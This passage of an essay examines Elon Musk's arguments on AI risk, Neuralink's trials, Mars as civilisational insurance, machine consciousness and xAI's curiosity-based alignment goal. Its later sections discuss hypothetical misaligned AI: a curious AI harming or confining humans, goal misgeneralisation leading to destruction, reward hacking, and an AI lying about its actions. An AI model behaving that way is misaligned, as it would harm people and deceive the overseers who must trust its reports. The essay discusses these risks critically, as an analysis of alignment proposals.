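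Musk's second safety argument is about the distribution of power. He told Axios that symbiosis could bring a "democratization of intelligence", so that nobody would monopolise it. In 2019 he wanted a robot to make implant surgery as routine as laser eye surgery, because he thought a large number of humans should determine the future. Spreading access to AI might well prevent a monopoly, but people can already use AI through a phone, and with an implant they would still depend on the company that runs the AI.

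### Neuralink in late 2026

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that a company can use to apply for permission to sell a device. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants and that its implant was still experimental. The company didn't say how many people would join the new trial or when it would end.

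Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two kinds of active trial. In one, people with quadriplegia control a computer or a robotic arm by thought, and one has used the arm to write on a whiteboard. In the other, Neuralink is trying to decode words from the brain activity of people with severe speech impairments. It has not yet started a planned trial for people with severe vision impairment, though it has put a visual implant in a blind cat. These projects are all meant to restore lost abilities or replace missing ones, and none would give a healthy person a new ability.

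The best-known participant is Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the implant, who moves a cursor with his mind. Vance, in *The Merge*, tells his story and notes that Musk sees in him a future where humans and machines become one. Arbaugh's measured speed reached about 8 bits per second and then 9.51 in July 2024, when only 15% of his electrodes were active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* Researchers usually score cursor tests of this kind with the formula

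R = (correct selections − wrong selections) × log₂(N − 1) / t

where N is the number of targets on the screen and t the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, for example, each correct selection would be worth 9.8 bits, so 9.51 bits per second would mean roughly one correct selection every second.

That is an excellent result for someone who cannot use his hands, and much faster than an earlier implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. It is slightly below the 10 to 12 bits per second that Zheng and Meister list for people at their best in laboratory movement tasks. Arbaugh's implant has brought him close to ordinary human performance, which supports Neuralink's medical case but does not test the bandwidth argument.

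In August 2024, Musk predicted that within a year or two someone with an implant would be able to outperform a professional video gamer because of faster reactions. Reaction time differs from bandwidth, since an implant could save the time a signal takes to travel from the brain to the hand without letting the player make more decisions per second.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* points out that researchers had enabled people to control computer games with their minds more than 20 years earlier. That is slow progress for a technology that has to be widespread before superintelligence arrives, or soon after. Going from 30 users to a million would take 15 doublings, so even if the number doubled every year, Neuralink wouldn't reach a million until about 2041. Those users would also need something much more capable than today's implants.

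### Calling for a slowdown while building AI

In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview of November 2023, Musk described himself as "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. He still wanted oversight of AI, but would now settle for less than the agency he had proposed in 2019. He said an objective third party should at least be able to inspect what the leading companies were doing and voice its concerns publicly, even if it couldn't enforce anything. He mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had left Google and spoken out about AI's dangers, and asked who would raise concerns there now.

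Such a referee could tell governments and the public about a danger that a company preferred to hide, but it couldn't stop the company from going ahead. Musk also spent part of the interview ridiculing the regulation of his rockets, including an order to play recorded sonic booms to a seal through headphones. It is consistent for him to want lighter rules for rockets and stricter ones for AI if he thinks AI could do far more damage. But his stories illustrate how a regulator can spend its effort on the wrong risks, and an AI agency could do the same.

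By then Musk was developing AI himself. In March 2023 he had registered a company, xAI, whose goal is to understand the universe. That same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. He told Fridman that xAI had trained its model, Grok, on 8,000 specialised chips and would more than double its computing power every couple of months for the next several months.

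Musk had responded to an AI danger before by starting a competitor. In the 2023 interview he traced OpenAI's origin to conversations with Google's cofounder Larry Page, who he said did not care about AI safety and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk estimated that Google then employed perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers. He helped set up OpenAI as a nonprofit alternative and gave it over $40 million, but by 2023 he was criticising it for pursuing "maximum profit" and keeping its work closed. OpenAI ended Google's dominance, but it also became another powerful company competing to develop AI.

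On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, Musk said there was about a 20% chance that AI would lead to annihilation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Musk backed the call, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

A developer can support a general slowdown and still keep working until one takes effect, because stopping alone might only let someone less careful take the lead. But every laboratory can reason this way, so they can all endorse a slowdown without any of them slowing down. They would need an agreement that applied to everyone and a way to detect cheating. The referee Musk proposed in 2023 could detect cheating, but a laboratory that broke the agreement would face only bad publicity unless a government gave the referee power to enforce the agreement.

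## Mars as insurance and the spread of consciousness

The safeguard Musk talks about in the 2021 interview is a city on Mars, which would let civilization survive a catastrophe rather than prevent one, as a slowdown or a regulator might.

Musk argues that, given enough time, some calamity will strike Earth, either caused by people or from outside, like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. If Earth escapes everything else, he expects the expanding Sun to make it too hot for life in about 500 million years. For the first time in Earth's four and a half billion years, one of its species can carry life to another planet. Musk said this opportunity might last a long time or a short time, so people should act while they can.

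Waiting a thousand years would use up only one part in 500,000 of the time left before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, so the urgency comes from nearer risks and from the possibility that people will lose the ability to go to Mars. Musk was worried that nobody had returned to the Moon in 49 years and wondered whether civilization had already peaked.

Musk would count a Mars city as a success only if it could survive after ships from Earth stopped coming, for whatever reason. He compared a city that lacked one critical ingredient to a long sea voyage with everything on board except vitamin C. The settlers would need their own iron refineries and chip factories, and he wasn't sure he would live to see a city that self-sufficient.

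### The great filter

Musk says that a city meeting this condition would have passed the "great filter", a term he borrows from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, starts from the observation that space near us seems dead. Something must therefore stop nearly all dead matter from ever becoming lasting life that spreads through space. Futility Closet's *The Great Filter* (2009) lists the steps: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, and finally an explosion of colonization. If p₁ to p₈ are the chances of completing each step, the chance of completing them all is

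P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

There are very roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe. If P were much larger than 1 in 10²², astronomers might expect to see other civilizations. They have seen none, so at least one step must be very improbable. People have reached the seventh step. If the improbable step is behind them, they have been lucky and probably have no neighbours. If it is the last step, something usually stops civilizations at about our stage.

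Musk uses the term "Great Filter" more narrowly, for a test that a civilization passes by settling a second planet. Hanson's filter covers every obstacle from dead matter onwards. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, puts the end point at a civilization visible on astronomical scales, and a Mars city would be far too small to qualify. Hanson's reasoning also does not show that settling a neighbouring planet is the hard part.

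The same reasoning also gives some grounds for doubting that settling Mars would help. Carl Shulman, quoted on the EA Forum, argues that if people adopt a strategy to avoid the filter, that is strong evidence it won't work, because other civilizations at our stage would presumably have thought of it too, yet none is visible. This counts against settling Mars only if a large part of the filter lies ahead, and nobody knows whether it does.

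### A million tons

Musk guessed that a self-sustaining city would need at least a million tons of cargo. In 2021 he put the cost of landing one ton on Mars at about $1 billion, and he wanted to cut that by a factor of at least 1,000:

1,000,000 tons × $1 billion per ton = $1 quadrillion

1,000,000 tons × $1 million per ton = $1 trillion

The first total is more than eight years of the world's economic output. The second comes to $40 billion a year for 25 years, which a few rich countries could afford. But that total covers only delivery, and the chip factories would cost extra.

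Most of the saving has to come from reusing the whole rocket. SpaceX's Falcon 9 loses its upper stage, which Musk said costs at least $10 million, on every flight. He thought a fully reusable Starship could in theory put over 100 tons into orbit for $1 million to $2 million, or at most $20,000 a ton. His target for Mars is 50 times higher, which allows for the cost of refuelling flights, heat shields and landing systems. The city would still need 10,000 landings at 100 tons a ship.

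### Five years at best, ten at worst

Musk predicted that humans would first land on Mars in five years at best and ten at worst. The five-year mark falls in December 2026, and no crewed landing is imminent. Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and delivered a batch of Starlink satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Two weeks later, Jones (2026) reported in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that the rocket still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

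According to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026), Musk told the podcaster Tim Pool that he now hopes to land on Mars without a crew in five or six years. In his worst case, people would already have landed by about then. Good launch opportunities come about every 26 months, so a crew that left at the next one after that would arrive in about 2034.

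SpaceX has also changed its first destination. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) still described Musk's idea of Mars as an insurance policy. In February he said the company would focus on building a city on the Moon, because that might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars. Kommersant reports that he expects Starship to land on the Moon in late 2028. A Moon city could survive a pandemic or an asteroid strike on Earth, but the Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen, so surviving without supply ships would be harder there than on Mars.

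Musk's AI plans also involve the Moon. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February, he described making solar cells and radiators there from lunar silicon and aluminium, adding chips from Earth, and shooting the finished AI satellites into deep space.

### What 1% per century adds up to

To explain the insurance, Musk supposed "for argument's sake" that there is a 1% chance per century of an event that ends civilization. If the risk per century is r and stays constant, the chance of at least one such event in n centuries is

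P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At 1% per century, this gives 9.6% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000.

Musk credited the 1% figure to Stephen Hawking, but Hawking's best-known warning contains no such number. According to The New Daily (2016), Hawking said at the BBC Reith Lectures in January 2016 that the yearly chance of a disaster might be low but "becomes a near certainty in the next thousand or 10,000 years". Musk's figure implies a lower risk. If "near certainty" means 95%, the risk would have to be about 3% per century to reach that level in 10,000 years, and 26% per century to reach it in 1,000. The astrophysicist Silk (2018) quoted Hawking's sentence when discussing asteroid impacts, but Hawking was talking about nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses.

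Hawking also thought that people would not establish self-sustaining colonies in space for at least a hundred years, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking warns of mankind wiping itself out* reported. If he was right, the insurance can't cover this century, which may be an unusually dangerous one. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His definition is broader than Musk's, since it includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord calls his figures rough, but they help to show which risks a Mars city would reduce:

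| Risk over the next century | Ord's estimate | Would a Mars city help? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes, unless the war reached Mars |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Probably, since the trip takes months |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Doubtful |
| All risks | 1 in 6 | Partly |

A second planet helps most when disasters strike the two separately. Suppose each planet faces a risk r per century and a share s of that risk hits both at once. The chance of losing both in the same century is then

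joint risk = s × r + ((1 − s) × r)²

With r at 1% and no shared risk, the joint risk is 0.01% per century, or about 1% over 10,000 years. If half the risk is shared, the joint risk is 0.5% per century, or about 40% over 10,000 years. That is lower than the 63% for a single planet, but most of the benefit is lost. Both results assume that the survivors resettle the lost planet before the next disaster. By Ord's figures, unaligned AI makes up about 60% of the total risk, so the value of a Mars city depends heavily on whether AI could reach it.

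Well-stocked shelters on Earth could also protect people from many of the same disasters as a Mars colony for much less money, though not from one that destroyed the whole planet. Becker, in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, points out that Mars has too little gravity, too much radiation, almost no air and poisonous dirt. Earth would still have air to breathe even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

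### Could a hostile AI follow?

Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, reportedly raised this problem with Musk at SpaceX's rocket factory around 2012. Accounts of the conversation differ. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Musk gave war, asteroids and the collapse of civilization as reasons to go to Mars, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and later invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. In the account carried by Financial Advisor, Musk brought up AI and called Mars a "bolt-hole", and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, also reports that Hassabis warned that machines might follow people to Mars.

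The objection is a good one. Distance protects Mars from threats that have to travel there physically, such as missiles or infected passengers, but software can arrive by radio. Musk told Fridman that a signal takes about four to 20 minutes to cross, which is why he thought Mars would need its own currency. A self-sustaining city would also have plenty of computers for an AI to run on. Cutting the radio link would protect the settlers only if they noticed the danger in time and hadn't already brought the same AI with them.

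Settlers on Mars would probably have brought the danger from AI with them. SpaceX merged with xAI in a $250 billion deal in February 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's Merger, Palantir's Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026). That month Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Musk that xAI's Grok would be on the ship, and asked why the danger wouldn't come along.

Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was his main worry, and that "the important thing is consciousness." He expected AI to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined in perhaps five or six years, and the human share of total intelligence eventually to fall below 1%. He didn't think people could stay in charge of something so much more intelligent. He considered it a good thing if intelligence continued into the future, ideally with human intelligence and consciousness included. He added that he was "very pro-human"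 and wanted people to be "along for the ride."

This answers the objection by changing what the insurance is for. In 2021 Musk wanted to protect humanity and Earth's other species. If the aim is only that some conscious intelligence survives, an AI that replaced people on both planets might count as a success, provided it was conscious. Isaacson describes Musk taking the other side in a quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party. Google's Larry Page asked why consciousness in a machine wouldn't be just as valuable, and Musk defended human consciousness as a precious flicker of light. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concludes that Musk would still prefer people to survive but "he's not all that torn up about it."

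### More consciousness, better questions

The 2021 interview already contains the beginnings of this view. When Fridman asks about the meaning of life, Musk cites Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer gives the ultimate answer as 42 and nobody knows the question. Musk treats the universe as the answer and says the hard part is working out what to ask about it. He assumes that increasing the "scope and scale" of consciousness, meaning how many types there are and how much of it exists, would help people find better questions. He therefore concludes that the increase is good, including an increase in "silicon consciousness".

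The second step depends more on intelligence than on consciousness, because a system that felt nothing might still propose a brilliant experiment. In 2026 Musk said he thought understanding required consciousness, but he gave no argument for it. Without one, the credo supports spreading intelligence whether or not anyone is conscious.

The conclusion also doesn't account for the new minds' well-being. If consciousness is good because it produces questions, a billion miserable physicists would be better than a million contented ones. Musk doesn't seem to believe that, judging by his comments about toasters a few minutes earlier in the interview.

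### The toaster and the cheery robot

Musk and Fridman had been discussing the butter robot from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, which learns that its only purpose is to pass the butter. Musk said a device can have "too much sentience", and that a toaster with the mind of a genius would hate its life because all it could do is make toast. He repeated the idea in 2026, saying that too much intelligence might make a self-driving car bored and that "You don't put Einstein in a car."

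So by Musk's own account, adding a conscious mind can make things worse. He said engineers could prevent this by not putting a powerful mind in a trivial job, or by changing what the mind wants. When Fridman suggested that a badly designed robot might be sad by default, Musk replied that robots are easier to reprogram than people, so someone could change its "optimization function" and have "a cheery robot."

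An optimization function, or objective, is the quantity that training makes a system maximise. Changing it changes what the system does, but not necessarily how it feels. A robot rewarded for smiling and saying it loves toast will learn to do both, and it might do so whether it felt joy, misery or nothing. The same uncertainty applies to the genius toaster. Boredom helps animals by pushing them to explore, but a machine won't necessarily feel it just because it is clever.

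In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that the risk is serious enough to justify banning, until 2050, research that aims at or knowingly risks creating artificial consciousness. On his account, a being suffers only if it is conscious, has a sense of self, has negative experiences and can't recognize them as mere representations. Removing the negative experiences, as Musk's remedy requires, would prevent suffering. But Metzinger worries that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that engineers could copy a suffering system any number of times. So he opposes creating the silicon consciousness that Musk favors, at least until the science improves.

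Philosophers disagree about whether it would be acceptable to engineer a robot that loves making toast. Steve Petersen defends the idea in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). He argues that a robot that wants to do laundry gets a satisfying life by doing it, and that people don't choose their basic desires either, since these come from genes and upbringing.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), where they imagine a conscious probe designed to delight in flying into the Sun and dying. They argue that if the probe deserves as much moral consideration as a person, it should be able to appreciate its own worth and be free to explore other values. Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing such beings to serve would violate their autonomy, even if they serve willingly. Parents also shape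 their children's desires, but they don't usually choose those desires for their own convenience and make them permanent. Musk's first way out, leaving the genius out of the toaster, avoids this problem.

If machines can't be conscious, the cheery robot is an ordinary appliance to which nothing matters, and the danger lies in the larger plan. If AI then replaced people, there would be ships, factories and discoveries but no one to enjoy them, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared to a Disneyland without children. If machines can be conscious, the future could contain far more happiness than today's world, or far more suffering. Musk admitted to Patel that machine consciousness is "more of a debatable thing" than machine intelligence, yet he wants to spread AI before anyone has settled the question.

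### "Understand the universe" as a goal for AI

By 2023 Musk had turned the credo into a goal for AI. He told Isaacson that xAI would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI" that cared about understanding the universe and would therefore probably want to preserve humanity, "because we are an interesting part of the universe." Isaacson noticed that this resembled the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*.

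In 2026 Musk explained the reasoning to Patel in more detail. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe must be curious and must exist, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. If it is curious about everything, it will also want to see what becomes of humanity. Musk loves Mars but finds it "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks, and he expects a curious AI to agree.

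Patel replied that people are also trying to understand the universe, but they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but instead set aside protected areas for them. Wild chimpanzees are still endangered, though, and their habitat keeps shrinking. The comparison suggests that humans might survive in reserves rather than in the expanding civilization Musk hopes for.

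Patel also asked why the AI wouldn't rather turn people's atoms into something else. Musk gave a better answer this time, saying that eliminating humanity would provide material for only a tiny number of extra robots, and the AI would lose all the information in humanity's future. But Patel pointed out that the AI could have variety without people by building a million different kinds of robot. It might also get most of the information from a small captive population. Mowshowitz notes that if the AI wants to predict humanity's future, the easiest one to predict is one in which humanity goes nowhere.

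The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had made similar objections soon after xAI's launch, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He writes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or scan everyone and study simulations instead. An AI that sought what is interesting might not even favour living things. By one standard measure, information is greatest where the next symbol is hardest to predict. Letters chosen at random carry log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits each, against about one for English text, so an AI that maximised information in this sense would prefer random letters to Shakespeare.

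Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goal they want. Trainers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explored lost cities and icy moons might do so because its actual goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that goal by destroying the solar system, leaving nothing to know. Alexander would rather build AI that follows orders, because people could tell it to stop.

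Musk objects to programming morality into an AI because someone has to decide whose morality to use. In 2023 he also feared that training an AI to be good could accidentally teach it to be the opposite. Alexander answers that OpenAI's heavy training of ChatGPT against Nazism made it anti-Nazi, and that if goals flipped so easily, a curious AI could also flip and start preferring moon dust to people. Choosing curiosity as the goal doesn't solve the first problem either, because Musk would still be deciding what the AI should value.

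Patel pressed Musk on whether seeking the truth makes an AI good. Physicists made real discoveries under the Nazis and the Soviets, so being right about physics doesn't guarantee decent values. Musk replied that scientists stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may excuse some of the scientists, but it doesn't show that an AI that is good at physics would care about people.

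Patel raised reward hacking, in which an AI learns to get a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Musk said "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket will blow up. Patel pointed out that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk said xAI was working on tools to trace an AI's mistakes and attempts at deception back to their origin in its training, and he praised Anthropic's work on looking inside models. Such tools would be useful whatever goal an AI had. Musk said there were only probabilities with Grok, but that trying to give it the right mission was better than not trying.
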